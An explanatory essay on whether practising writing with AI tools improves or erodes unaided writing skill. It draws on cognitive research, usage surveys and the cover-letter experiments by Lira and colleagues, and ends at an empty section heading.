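# Can writing with AI build or replace the skill of writing?

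## What does learning to write involve, and where does AI enter?

Learning to write, in the sense that matters to schools and employers, means learning to work out what a particular reader needs to be told, put it into sentences and improve the result. Most people learn this slowly, by writing a lot and finding out what went wrong. Since late 2022, people have also been able to get a finished text from a language model, an AI system that produces text in response to instructions. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, can turn a one-line request into a competent essay or letter in seconds.

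Someone who writes with AI might pick up good habits from its examples, or might lose the ability to write without help through lack of practice. For people who already write very well, the question is whether an AI draft helps or mostly gets in their way. Judging the evidence on either question requires some understanding of what writers do when they compose and which parts of that work AI can take over.

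### What writers do when they compose

In the late 1970s the psychologist John Hayes and the rhetoric scholar Linda Flower began asking college students to think aloud while they wrote, and studied the transcripts. The theory they published in 1981 has shaped most later research. In *the process of writing*, Thomson (2026) rereads it and finds that it still describes the work quite well. Flower and Hayes named three processes. Planning means setting goals, finding ideas and putting them in order. Translating means putting ideas into sentences. Reviewing means reading what is on the page, judging it and changing it. Throughout, the writer draws on memory of the topic, of readers and of how such texts usually go, and has to fit each new sentence to the ones already written.

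These processes do not come in a fixed order. Thomson stresses that planning goes on in the middle of sentences and that revision can begin before there is a word on the page. Suppose a student, Owen, has to write an essay on whether his town should close its swimming pool. He wants to defend the pool, and he opens by writing that it is good for everyone. When he rereads the sentence, he realizes that he doesn't know anybody over thirty who goes, so he starts planning again before he has written a second sentence. He could find out who swims there on weekday mornings, or he could argue that a town should pay for some things that only some people use.

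Thinking aloud captures only what writers can put into words, so the method revealed little about how sentences form. Hayes also revised his model in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*. The later version includes working memory (the small store that holds whatever one is attending to), motivation and transcription (getting words down), and it no longer treats planning and reviewing as separate writing processes. The older names are still convenient labels for jobs that someone or something has to do before a text is finished.

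In 1987, Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, who studied both children's and adults' writing, drew a different distinction, between two ways of composing. They called the simpler one "knowledge telling." The writer works out what the topic is and what kind of text the teacher wants, searches memory for something that fits, writes it down, and uses that sentence as the cue for the next search. Owen, writing like this, would report that the pool is old, that it costs money, and that children like it, then stop when he ran out of things to say. The page might be decent, but writing it would barely change what he knows about the pool.

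In their other model, knowledge transforming, the writer works on two problems at once: what is true, and what will work on this reader. Work on either problem can change the writer's answer to the other. Suppose Owen wants to persuade a councillor who worries about the budget. He looks up the running costs, finds that most of them are for winter heating, and ends up arguing for a shorter season, which he did not believe in when he started. Researchers have found that knowledge telling describes inexperienced writers reasonably well. There is less evidence for the transforming model, and both are idealisations, since skilled adults also tell what they know in routine emails. But the contrast explains how two people can hand in similar pages after very different amounts of thinking, a difference that is even harder to see when a machine supplies the page.

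### Four ways to use a model

The phrase "using AI to write" covers at least four arrangements, which leave different parts of the work to the person.

| Arrangement | Planning | Putting ideas into sentences | Reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes everything | Model, once the person has set the task | Model | Model, or nobody |
| The model drafts and the person edits | Mostly model | Mostly model | Person |
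| The person drafts and the model revises | Person | Person first, then model | Mostly model |
| The model only comments or explains | Person | Person | Model points out problems, person fixes them |

In the first two rows, the model writes the text. This is delegation, which some researchers call automation. The model's draft is the first version, which the person then edits. In the last row, the model explains, asks questions or comments while the person does the writing, which is usually called augmentation. The third row falls somewhere in between. Owen is still the author of his essay if a model corrects his commas, but arguably not if it rewrites every paragraph.

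The division of labour in the table's second arrangement is partly misleading, because some of the reviewing depends on planning. Owen can check that a model's draft reads well, but to notice that the essay should have been about heating bills, he would have to do the planning that the draft spared him. Reviewing consists of noticing problems and fixing them, and even comments, the lightest form of help, can take over the noticing. If a model's comment is about whether the pool is really good for adults, Owen still has to repair the argument, but he didn't have to find the weakness himself.

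In the student survey behind *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), AI use was spread fairly evenly across the stages of writing overall, but individual students tended to concentrate it in a few. Some relied on AI early, for ideas, sources and plans, some late, for drafting and reviewing, and others at both ends. How people work with AI also seems to depend on the product. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which analyses use of the company's Claude models, the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds. In Claude Code, a tool built for handing over longer jobs, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt, although the requests were similar. The number of rounds doesn't show whether people were helping to write the piece or just asking Claude to make it punchier.

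### How many people write with AI

A great many do. In October 2025 Gallup put questions about AI to a nationally representative sample of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28, in a survey that Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, report. In the previous month 45% had used AI for writing. Only using it as a replacement for Google was more common, at 64%; help with maths stood at 23%. (Most of the same people thought that AI makes people lazier.)

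In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated classifier to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. According to figures that Lira and colleagues cite from the study, writing made up 24% of all messages and 40% of those related to work. Roughly two-thirds of the writing requests asked for changes to an existing text, which suggests that users ask for revision much more often than for a new draft. But that two-thirds includes translation as well as editing and critique, and the text that a user pastes in may be a colleague's or an earlier model's draft.

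The companies' newer releases give rankings more often than percentages. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), creating written and visual material was still the most common work-related use in the first quarter of the year, but its share was shrinking as more specialised tasks grew. The amount of writing may not have fallen, since total use has grown and more than a billion people now use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that writing was still among the leading uses in August, and that people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete or create something at work as outside it. These figures leave out accounts that employers and universities manage, where a good deal of writing presumably happens. Anthropic reports that about a third of Claude conversations produce written deliverables such as documents and presentations.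 In conversations about coursework, the most common products were documents and reports (21%) and explanations (20%), while academic papers made up 6%.

Among students, whether they use AI at all has almost stopped being an interesting question. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025, and 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years before. What they had done with it ranged widely:

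- 61% had asked AI to explain concepts
- 39% had used it to structure their thoughts
- 25% had generated text and edited it before putting it into their work
- 12% had put AI-generated text in directly, against 3% in 2024

These groups overlap. A student who did something once counts the same as one who does it every week, and text included "directly" might be a sentence or a whole essay. So the 12% is a poor estimate of how many undergraduates delegate their writing outright, though the trend is clear enough.

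American surveys show a similar spread. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, found that 54% of 1,458 teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork and 35% had used them to edit something they wrote, while one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) cites a survey of more than 6,600 graduating seniors at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 57% had used AI to brainstorm for writing projects or presentations and 31% to draft responses to written assignments. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) follows an introductory computing course over three years, in which students used AI mainly for grammar and form. For the first essay, the figure was 65% in 2024, 61% in 2025 and 91% in 2026. In 2026, however, the course expected students to use AI within a set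 workflow, so the jump reflects the assignment at least as much as the students.

*AI is changing how students learn* (Medzerian, 2025) describes a University of Southern California survey of 1,000 US college students. Most used AI for what the researchers call executive help, meaning a quick answer for minimal effort. Instrumental help, by contrast, clarifies a concept or builds a skill. This finding seems to conflict a little with the 61% of British undergraduates who had asked for explanations. Both results can be true, since a student who once asked for an explanation and now asks for answers every week belongs in both groups. Students also have some reason to mention the more respectable use. The USC researchers also found that students whose professors encouraged thoughtful use were more likely to seek instrumental help. A survey can't establish whether the encouragement caused this,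 because students who want to learn may also choose, or better remember, professors who encourage thoughtful use.

Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, concludes that when nearly everyone uses AI, knowing that a student used it doesn't show whether they weighed and selected from its output or submitted it unchanged. The finished essay may not show this either.

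### Better texts and better writers

Suppose markers score Owen's essays out of 100 without knowing how he wrote them. In September he writes one essay alone and scores 58. The same week he writes another, starting from an AI model's draft, and scores 81. In December he does both again on new topics, and scores 61 alone and 84 with the model.

Owen's scores of 81 and 84 measure assisted performance, the quality of what he produces with AI. His scores of 58 and 61 are for unaided writing, and only these are relevant to learning, which is a lasting change in what he can do by himself. His unaided score rose 3 points over the term. The 23-point jump in September was real, and useful if he needed a good essay by Friday. But it appeared within a week, before he could have learned much, and he would have lost it without access to the AI. A student whose unaided score was 40 might have got the same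 81 with AI.

Even the 3-point gain means little without a comparison, because Owen also had a term of lessons. If similar classmates who wrote without AI went from 58 to 66, his way of working probably reduced his gain by 5 points. If they only reached 59, it probably helped. One boy and a few classmates could differ for many reasons, so the more convincing studies randomly assign many people to practise with or without AI, then test everybody alone. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a sizeable difference at the end is hard to explain by anything except the practice. The timing of the test matters too, because people tested straight after practice may rely on a trick they will have forgotten by the following week.

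Owen's opinion is a poor substitute. When work goes smoothly or the result looks good, people can believe they have learned a skill when they haven't. This is called the illusion of mastery, and an essay that scores 81 could easily produce it.

Since studies mark writing on different scales, researchers usually convert their results into an effect size, written *d* or given in standard deviations (SD). The calculation is short:

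*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is the usual spread of scores around the average. If one group averages 66 and another 60, and the standard deviation is 12, then *d* is 0.5. Zero means no difference, and a minus sign means the first group did worse. When scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 places the average member of the higher group above 58% of the lower group, a *d* of 0.5 above 69%, and a *d* of 1 above 84%. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, as a fallback when nothing better was known about the subject. *d* also depends on what the markers were scoring, and it doesn't measure whether anyone outside the study would notice the difference.

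An experiment by Lira and colleagues illustrates that last problem. Adults who had practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote higher-scoring letters alone than adults who had practised without it (*d* = 0.38), which put their average writer above about 65% of the other group. When other people read pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview, letters from the AI-practice group won 54% of the time, compared with 50% for the other group's letters. The writing score measured how closely a letter followed five principles from a short lesson, and people deciding whom to interview presumably also care about other things.

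## What does composing a text teach that polishing one does not?

The gain from AI practice in the cover-letter experiment would surprise many writing teachers, who believe that people learn to write by doing the hard part themselves. Much of the research behind that belief predates ChatGPT, and a lot of it concerns word lists, violinists and science lessons. Some of this research applies to essays better than the rest.

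### Remembering what one has produced

People remember a word better if they come up with it than if they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. In the classic experiment, people either read the pair WINTER and SNOW or see WINTER followed by an S and three blanks, and fill in the rest. Later they are more likely to remember SNOW if they filled it in. According to *The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), the advantage over reading averages 0.40 SD across 86 studies. The effect also appears with trivia questions and mathematical problems (Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm, 2007).

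*Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) pooled 20 studies that used whole passages, which are closer to essays than word pairs are. Participants either read a passage or restored a damaged version of it, for example by filling in missing letters or putting jumbled sentences back in order. Those who restored it did better on later tests, by 0.41 standard deviations on average. The smaller studies showed suspiciously large effects, and one correction for that lowered the average to 0.28. Extra time on the text doesn't seem to explain the advantage, which was about as large in studies that limited everybody's time. But the advantage was close to zero (0.05) for passages of more than 900 words, a length many student essays exceed, though only 12 of the 129 results came from passages that long.

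The kind of task mattered too. When the passage was informational, putting sentences in order helped a lot (0.77) and filling in letters helped only a little (0.23). One explanation is that readers of an informational text already notice its separate facts but are less likely to work out how those facts connect unless a task makes them. Composing an argument constantly requires making such connections, which gives some support to the idea that composing teaches. But nobody in these studies composed anything, and the tests measured only what people remembered of the passage. If Owen writes his own sentences about the pool's heating costs, he will probably remember those costs better than if he reads them in a model's draft. The studies don't show whether his next essay, about school lunches, will be any better written.

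### Practice that is hard in the right way

The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but learning more durable, such as spreading practice over several days or mixing up tasks. *Training writing skills* (Kellogg, 2008) describes an experiment that tested mixing with children's handwriting. Some children wrote the same letter repeatedly, while others got a random letter each time. The children with random letters did worse during practice but better when tested 20 minutes or a day later. A teacher who watched only the practice would have picked the wrong method, just as a marker who saw only Owen's 81 would misjudge what he had learned.

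Schindler and Richter favour the theory that a difficulty helps only when it prompts thinking that is relevant to the later test and that the learner would not have done anyway. For example, typing an essay with one finger is hard but doesn't teach anyone to argue.

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, attributed expertise to years of deliberate practice, meaning effortful activities designed to improve performance. The best violinists in Ericsson's research had practised alone for more than 10,000 hours, compared with 5,000 for the least accomplished experts. These figures don't prove that practice caused the difference, since people who are doing well have more reason to keep practising. Researchers still disagree about how much of expertise practice explains. Kellogg applies the idea to writers, arguing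 that they need to want to improve, work hard at tasks just within their reach, get feedback, and do this a great many times.

Ericsson points out in *Deliberate Practice and Acquisition of Expert Performance* that how long professionals have worked is only weakly related to how well they perform. Someone who writes reports for thirty years could stop improving after two.

Kellogg thinks writing takes so much practice because it overloads working memory. A skilled writer keeps track of their idea, what their words actually mean and how a reader might take them, while also planning, forming sentences and reviewing. In one study that Kellogg describes, people tried to write something interesting while deciding which foot to press a pedal with. As the decisions came faster, their sentences got shorter and then became ungrammatical, until the writers could only repeat a single word and finally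 a single letter.

Practice makes each part of writing less demanding, which frees attention for the others. If that is right, a person who only reviews finished drafts misses the practice of doing all the parts together. But Kellogg wants learners to work up to that. Writing an outline first, for instance, leaves more attention for the sentences. By the same reasoning, a model could take over one part for a while, provided the learner eventually takes it back.

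The most direct evidence in Kellogg's article is a study of accounting students by Johnstone, Ashbaugh and Warfield (2002). The students took two writing-intensive business courses in their third year of university and two more in their fourth. By the end they wrote better than they had in their second year, while students in other subjects who took no such courses got slightly worse. The students had chosen their own subjects, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The courses also included consistent, thorough feedback, so the result is as much evidence for feedback as for practice.

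### When a thought has to become a sentence

Owen can believe for weeks that the pool costs too much in winter without noticing that he has no idea what it costs. He is likely to notice when he writes "The pool costs too much in winter because" and has to finish the sentence. *Writing as a Mode of Learning* (Emig, 1977) gives a classic account of why this happens. Emig draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who observed that the speech in a person's head is extremely compact because thinkers can leave out whatever they already know. A reader needs the missing subjects, reasons and connections, and writers who try to supply them may find that they don't have them. Writers can also compare the words on the page with what they meant, and writing is slow enough to give them time to reconsider.

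Emig went further and called writing a "unique" way of learning, which would mean that talking a problem over could not replace it. The essay has little evidence for this claim, and its passages on the two halves of the brain look dated. Emig knew the case was incomplete and ended by asking for experiments.

Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay (2020), in *The effects of writing on learning in science, social studies, and mathematics*, pooled 56 experiments in which school pupils wrote about what they were studying. The comparison groups covered the same content in the same time but wrote less, or nothing. The pupils who wrote learned more, by 0.30 SD on average. The benefit was similar in all three subjects and from primary school to high school. *Learning through writing* (2023), a summary for teachers by Clearing House Unterricht, reports that the studies covered 6,235 pupils and gives 0.20 to 0.41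 as the plausible range for the average.

One of the 56 was a study of 73 tenth-grade biology students by Hand, Hohenshell and Prain (2004). All wrote a textbook article on a biotechnology topic for younger students. Two of the four classes then developed their ideas further in a short newspaper article, while the other two did ordinary classwork, such as copying from the board or filling in worksheets. The two groups scored about the same after the first article. After the second article, the classes that had written it scored 0.70 SD higher than the others, and eight weeks later they scored 1.09 SD higher. With only four classes, some other difference between them could explain part of the gap. Still, the extra task was a good one because it made students explain familiar material to a different reader.

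The average hides a lot of variation. The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet, noted that in 18% of the studies the pupils who wrote learned less than the others, and that the researchers could not explain why. Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023) gives separate averages for different kinds of study, including these:

| Kind of study | Average effect (SD) |
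|---|---|
| Pupils got prompts to reflect on their own thinking | 0.40 |
| Pupils got no such prompts | 0.15 |
| Pupils analysed or interpreted the material | 0.36 |
| Pupils recorded information | 0.18 |
| Open-ended test | 0.38 |
| Multiple-choice test | 0.10 |
| True experiment | 0.21 |
| Quasi-experiment (no random assignment) | 0.42 |

Graham and colleagues found that none of these differences was statistically reliable, so they are hints at best. The figures for prompts and analysis do fit a wider change in researchers' views. Klein and Boscolo recount in *Trends in Research on Writing as a Learning Activity* that scholars used to think producing text inherently led to thinking, whereas later research has tied the benefit to how writers direct their own work. A pupil who fills a page without asking whether it makes sense may get little from it. The gap between the two kinds of test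 could mean that some pupils had simply got better at writing answers. The lower figure for true experiments suggests that the real benefit may be closer to 0.2 than to 0.3.

All these tests covered school subjects and didn't measure whether anyone had become a better writer. The comparison groups also didn't polish a ready-made text, so the meta-analysis supports the claim that writing teaches more than not writing, but not the stronger claim that composing teaches more than editing.

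### The same paragraph, composed and polished

Here is what Owen might write for the councillor who worries about the budget:

> The town should keep its swimming pool but close it from November to March. The pool costs £180,000 a year to run, and £100,000 of that goes on heating it in those five months, when it gets only a fifth of its visitors. Some of them are retired people who swim every morning and have nowhere else to go, and a winter closure would be hard on them. But if the council shuts the pool for good, they lose the summer as well.

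To get there, he had to decide:

- what to propose, once the figures had spoiled his plan to defend the pool all year round
- whose mind to change, and so whether to open with money or with children learning to swim
- which figures to look for (he needed the winter visitor numbers as well as the costs, because an expensive month might be worth paying for if the pool was full)
- whether to mention the retired swimmers, who weaken his case
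- how to answer them without pretending that they lose nothing
- what to leave out, including some facts about the pool's history that took him an hour to find

Now suppose that a model with access to the council's accounts gives him exactly the same paragraph. He still has to decide:

- whether the figures are right
- whether the retired swimmers really have nowhere else to go
- whether any of the sentences are clumsy, or don't sound like him
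- whether he agrees with it

The tasks on the second list are real work, and they can lead back to composing. If Owen checks on the retired swimmers, he might find out about a heated pool two miles away and have to rebuild the argument. An editor can also reopen any decision on the first list, but nothing in the draft requires it. He may not even realise there was anything to decide, because the paragraph doesn't show the plans and facts that someone composing it would have tried and dropped.

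A worse draft might teach him more. If the model had given him four vague sentences about a vital community hub, he would have had to work out what he wanted to say. He can hand in this paragraph without doing that, after changing only "hard on" to "tough on".

### What people learn from revising

Cutting, checking and judging are skills too, and inexperienced writers are often bad at them. In a 1980 study that Kellogg cites, Nancy Sommers found that professional writers restructured their texts and worried about the shape of the argument and their readers, while first-year college students mostly swapped one word for another. But in a later experiment, eight minutes of instruction in revising the whole text helped college students write better second drafts. Kellogg thinks the students already knew how to make larger changes but had no attention to spare for them.

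Starting from someone else's draft might free some of that attention. Kellogg also notes that young writers can fix ambiguities in other people's texts but not in their own, presumably because they know what they meant. So a draft from another person, or from a model, could be a good place to practise finding faults.

Research on sentence combining, a classroom exercise in which students join short sentences that someone else wrote, suggests that working on ready-made text can improve a person's own writing. A meta-analysis by Steve Graham and Dolores Perin (2007), cited by Kellogg, found that the exercise improved adolescents' writing by 0.50 standard deviations. Teaching students strategies for planning, revising and editing improved it by 0.82, and having them do planning activities before they wrote improved it by 0.32. The two larger effects both came from explicit teaching followed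 by practice, whereas someone who tidies up a model's email before sending it gets only the practice.

Revising a text may not be the best way to learn revision. In a study by Couzijn and Rijlaarsdam (1996), students learned much more about revision from watching readers respond to a text than from revising one themselves. Watching readers worked best when the text was the student's own and the student also got written feedback, so to benefit most, a student still has to compose a text first.

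### When skipping the work does little harm

If composing teaches in these ways, having a model do it should hold writers back only when they would have learned something from the work and don't learn it another way, neither of which is always true.

Some of the effort in writing, such as formatting references, retyping a draft or composing routine polite refusals, takes time but teaches very little. A long session the night before a deadline is hard, but Kellogg warns that such binges can exhaust and frustrate people, and recommends writing for a few hours a day at most. How much the effort teaches also depends on the writer. An adult learns almost nothing from spelling out familiar words, whereas children who aren't fluent at handwriting or typing by about twelve have more trouble with the rest of writing later.

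Reading more effectively can sometimes give people the same memory benefit as generating the material themselves (the generation effect). In *Processing strategies and the generation effect*, DeWinstanley and Bjork (2004) let participants experience that they remembered what they generated better than what they read. On later material the advantage disappeared, because the participants had started to process what they read more effectively. Something similar may happen with writing. A person who has composed a lot of arguments knows what to look for in a model's draft, and might learn from it as they would from any good example. Someone who has never had to choose between two openings may not notice that the draft's opening reflects a choice. If so, it would matter that people compose first and delegate later.

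What the person would have done otherwise also matters. The comparison students in the accounting study spent two years at university, presumably writing essays for much of that time, and did not improve. Useful feedback takes teachers a lot of work, and Kellogg observes that students often wait days or weeks for it. Owen loses a good deal if he delegates an essay that a good teacher would have gone through with him the next morning, but much less if the teacher would have returned it three weeks later with only a tick at the bottom.

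## Can practising with an AI tool improve later unaided writing?

Practising with an AI tool can improve later unaided writing, at least for cover letters and for a day or so. Lira and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 7,000 adults in total. People who had practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote higher-scoring ones without it than people who had practised alone, looked at examples on Google or got help from a professional editor. The implications for the value of composing depend on what the participants practised and how the researchers scored their letters.

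### How the experiments worked

The first experiment is called Study 2, because Study 1 was the Gallup survey. Its 2,238 participants went through these steps:

1. They spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter, as a pretest.
2. They took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing: use fewer words and ideas, keep the sentences simple, make the main points easy to find, format enough but no more, and make it easy for the reader to respond.
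3. They practised by rewriting another letter. The researchers randomly assigned some people to do this alone and some to use the AI tool, while a third group skipped the practice.
4. They had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter, with no AI and no copying and pasting. There was a bonus for doing well.
5. The researchers invited them back a day later for a similar test, and 87% came.

People gave the tool a letter, without needing any clever prompting, and got back a version that followed the five principles. They could edit this version before submitting it. In the paper's example, an applicant for a customer service job opens with a sentence of about 60 words on enthusiasm, experience and passion, and the tool replaces most of it with a list under three short headings. Nearly everyone (95%) changed something in the tool's version, so they were practising on a draft written by AI.

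GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored each letter from 0 to 10 on each of the five principles, and the writing score was the average. The people who chose between pairs of applicants didn't know how the writers had practised.

| Experiment | How people practised | Average score when later writing alone | Interview choices won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | Not at all | 4.39 | 47% |
| Study 2 | Alone | 4.51 | 50% |
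| Study 2 | With the AI tool | 4.98 | 54% |
| Study 3 | With Google results | 4.24 | 47% |
| Study 3 | With an editor's feedback | 4.55 | 51% |
| Study 3 | With the AI tool | 4.77 | 51% |
| Study 4 | Alone | 4.55 | 47% |
| Study 4 | With the AI tool | 5.00 | 51% |
| Study 4 | Only saw an AI-revised letter | 5.02 | 52% |

(The scores are plain averages. The effect sizes below also take account of age, education, pretest score and so on.)

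The 0.38 SD advantage over solo practice mentioned earlier comes from Study 2. It was 0.41 SD a day later, so what people had learned lasted overnight. People who practised alone did not do detectably better than those who skipped practice, with differences of 0.09 SD on the day and 0.05 SD the next day. Even the solo group had a little help from AI, because after practising they saw their letter again with one AI-written suggestion that quoted a phrase and offered a better one.

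The AI group also worked less hard by their own account, and they practised for slightly less time (3.7 minutes against 4.2). It is unclear how much less they typed. Lira and colleagues report about a quarter as many keystrokes, but the averages in their supplement are 383 for the AI group and 431 for the solo group, only 11% fewer. Both figures could be right if most people in the AI group typed very little and a few rewrote the letter extensively. In the test, the AI group typed about 9% more than the solo group, so the easy practice doesn't seem to have made them lazy.

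Study 3, with 2,997 people, compared the AI tool with other kinds of help. Everyone first rewrote a letter alone. The next day they improved it with the AI tool, with Google results for cover letter examples, or with comments and a rewritten version from one of nearly fifty professional editors, who had 25 years' experience on average. Everyone then wrote a new letter unaided. On that letter, the AI group scored 0.46 SD higher than the Google group, though half of the Google group had spent no more than about 1.3 minutes looking at results. The AI group also scored 0.20 SD higher than the group helped by editors. Fatigue among the editors doesn't explain this difference, because their revisions got slightly better as they worked through the letters.

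People choosing whom to interview liked the AI group's letters and the editors' group's letters equally, even though the AI group had seen better examples. When the researchers ran the tool on the same letters that the editors had revised, people were about twice as likely to prefer the tool's version as the editors'. The people who practised with the tool did not reproduce that advantage in their own letters.

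### Learning from an example

In Study 4, with 2,003 people, one group didn't practise and instead looked at a letter that AI had already revised, which they couldn't edit, before taking the test. They scored 0.37 SD higher on it than the solo group, although they had spent about three minutes less on the practice stage. People who practised with the tool scored 0.34 SD higher than the solo group, so being able to edit the tool's version seems to have taught them nothing extra.

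The advantages were similar a day later (0.32 for seeing the letter, 0.29 for using the tool). But these figures pool three batches, about 600 people in total, and the researchers had registered a plan in advance for only one of them. In that batch, practice with the tool beat practice alone by just 0.07. The batch was small enough that this low figure could be due to chance, and the next-day result from Study 2 comes from far more people.

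Lira and colleagues conclude that people learned from the AI's example. A rule like "less is more" is easy to agree with but hard to apply, so it helps to see it applied to an actual letter. The improvement didn't come from the participants' own edits. The AI's letters scored 7.72 unedited and 6.08 after people using the tool had edited them. Some of those edits may have restored details or warmth that the score ignores, but they made the letters follow the five principles less well.

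The idea that studying examples can teach more than practice predates language models. In 1985 the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper reported that students who studied worked algebra problems later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had spent the time solving problems themselves. The usual explanation is that a beginner who is struggling to find an answer has little attention left for noticing how the method works. The benefit did not extend to different kinds of problems, so a test that uses another cover letter may not show whether people have improved at other kinds of writing.

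Writing teachers have long handed out model texts too, with modest results. In Graham and Perin's 2007 meta-analysis, studying models improved adolescents' writing by 0.25 standard deviations, half the effect of sentence combining. One difficulty is that a finished essay, unlike a worked algebra problem, doesn't show the steps that produced it. Pupils can see more of those steps by watching somebody write. In a 2002 Dutch experiment, Martine Braaksma and colleagues had pupils watch two other pupils doing writing tasks. Weaker pupils learned more from concentrating on the weaker writer, while stronger pupils learned more from concentrating on the better one.

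A bad letter shown with its revision falls somewhere between a worked problem and a finished essay, because the reader can compare the two versions and see what changed. Jennifer Meyer, an education researcher, told The Hechinger Report that students could learn from an AI essay in a similar way, by analysing its arguments, structure and sentences and then writing a new draft in their own words. Meyer hypothesised that this works if students spend a lot of time and thought on it. The people in Study 4 needed very little time or thought, but noticing a bulleted list takes less study than working out how an argument fits together.

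Lira and colleagues also credit the AI with tailoring its examples to the learner, but Study 2 doesn't support this. Everybody worked on a letter that the researchers had supplied, and 90% gave it to the tool unaltered, so the tool tailored its example to the letter and not to the person. A teacher could have handed out the same example, but couldn't produce one within seconds for every letter that every student writes.

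### What people expected, and what they noticed

Before releasing their results, Lira and colleagues showed 150 people the design of Study 2 and asked them to rank the groups by how much each would learn. About 65% ranked practising alone above practising with AI. One of them objected that AI "essentially just gives them the answer", but this is roughly what turned out to help. Another 150 people imagined taking part in Study 3. They would have paid 38 cents out of a possible dollar for an editor's feedback and 28 cents for the tool's.

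Many people share the forecasters' pessimism. In the Gallup survey, 79% of young adults agreed that AI makes people lazier, 63% that it makes them less smart and 62% that it makes them learn less. Lira told Fortune (2026) that the survey had found "deep ambivalence", which seems right for a generation that uses AI so much. Brookings cites a Pew survey from September 2025 in which 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, about 20 points more than among those over 65. In a later Gallup poll reported by Gizmodo, 42% thought AI would do more harm than good to critical thinking. A July 2025 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) found that American adults in general also expected AI's effects on human capacities to be mostly negative.

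The cover-letter experiments don't refute these opinions, because the pollsters asked about AI in general. Someone who has watched classmates paste in answers may be right that AI made them lazy. But the experiments do show that less effort doesn't always lead to less learning. Forecasters correctly predicted that participants would put in less effort, but wrongly expected them to learn less as a result.

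There was also no sign of an illusion of mastery. The AI group in Study 2 thought they had learned about as much as the other groups thought they had, rated their own writing no higher, and were about as likely as the solo group to ask for more feedback. But this doesn't mean that people judged their learning accurately. The solo group had gained almost nothing from practice and the AI group had gained something, yet their ratings were nearly the same. (In Study 3 people did better. Both the AI group and the editors' group realised that they had learned more than the Google group.)

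The AI group may have rated their own learning modestly because of the timing. The researchers showed them the letter they had submitted, along with a suggestion for improving it, just before asking for the rating. Someone who sends an email written by a model and hears nothing back gets no such correction. That could be why Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, still warns that letting AI write for you creates an illusion of mastery, despite counting 49 of 75 studies of AI in education as broadly positive.

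### Does a higher score mean a better letter?

An effect of 0.38 SD is easier to picture as a contest between two letters, one picked at random from each group. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the chance that the letter from the higher group wins is

*P* = Φ(*d* ÷ √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. Here 0.38 ÷ 1.41 is 0.27, and 61% of the curve lies below that, so an AI-practice letter outscores a solo letter about 61% of the time. (The earlier figure of 65% is higher because it starts from the average AI-practice writer, not a random one.)

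The human choices were closer (54% against 50%), but each letter was compared with letters from both of the other groups. If the groups' advantages add up, AI-practice letters would beat solo letters about 53% of the time head to head. In 100 random pairs, GPT-4o would give the AI-practice letter the higher score in about 61, and a person would pick it for interview in about 53. Some of this gap arises because readers have different tastes and sometimes read carelessly, which pulls their choices towards 50. I would still expect a real improvement in the letters to persuade more than three extra readers in a hundred.

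Most of the AI group's advantage over the solo group in Study 2 came from layout. Two of the five principles, formatting and easy navigation, account for about 70% of it. Formatting alone accounts for nearly half, and simpler sentences for only 8%. GPT-4o's instructions were to reward features such as headings, bold type and a clear order. One look at a letter was probably enough because people can pick up headings and bold type that quickly.

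GPT-4o might also favour letters that resemble AI writing. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), models wrote cover letters from CVs and job descriptions, and AI judges favoured some models' letters regardless of how good the candidate was. People wrote their own letters in the cover-letter tests, but those who have just studied an AI's letter presumably write a little more like an AI.

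Lira and colleagues checked whether their results depended on using GPT-4o as the judge. Lira and an assistant scored 100 of the letters, and their average matched GPT-4o's scores about as well (a correlation of 0.70) as their scores matched each other (0.74). The team also had Claude score the letters. With Claude's scores, the advantage of AI practice over solo practice grew in Study 4 but fell from 0.38 to 0.28 in Study 2, and the advantage over editors in Study 3 fell from 0.20 to 0.12, although the team reports that the effects did not shrink. Because the effects were still present with a different judge, they are unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4o. But the human scorers and Claude applied the same five principles, so we can't tell from their scores whether the letters were more persuasive.

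Four economists at Tilburg University had recruiters from companies including Philips and PwC judge cover letters that job seekers had written with or without ChatGPT, according to SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026). IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* (2026) reports that AI improved the standard parts of the letters but barely raised the chance of an interview. It left the applicant's motivation, often what recruiters care about most, largely unchanged. The experiment measured assisted performance, not learning. Still, if recruiters mostly want to know why someone is applying, learning to lay out a letter better won't help an applicant much.

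### From a supplied letter to one's own ideas

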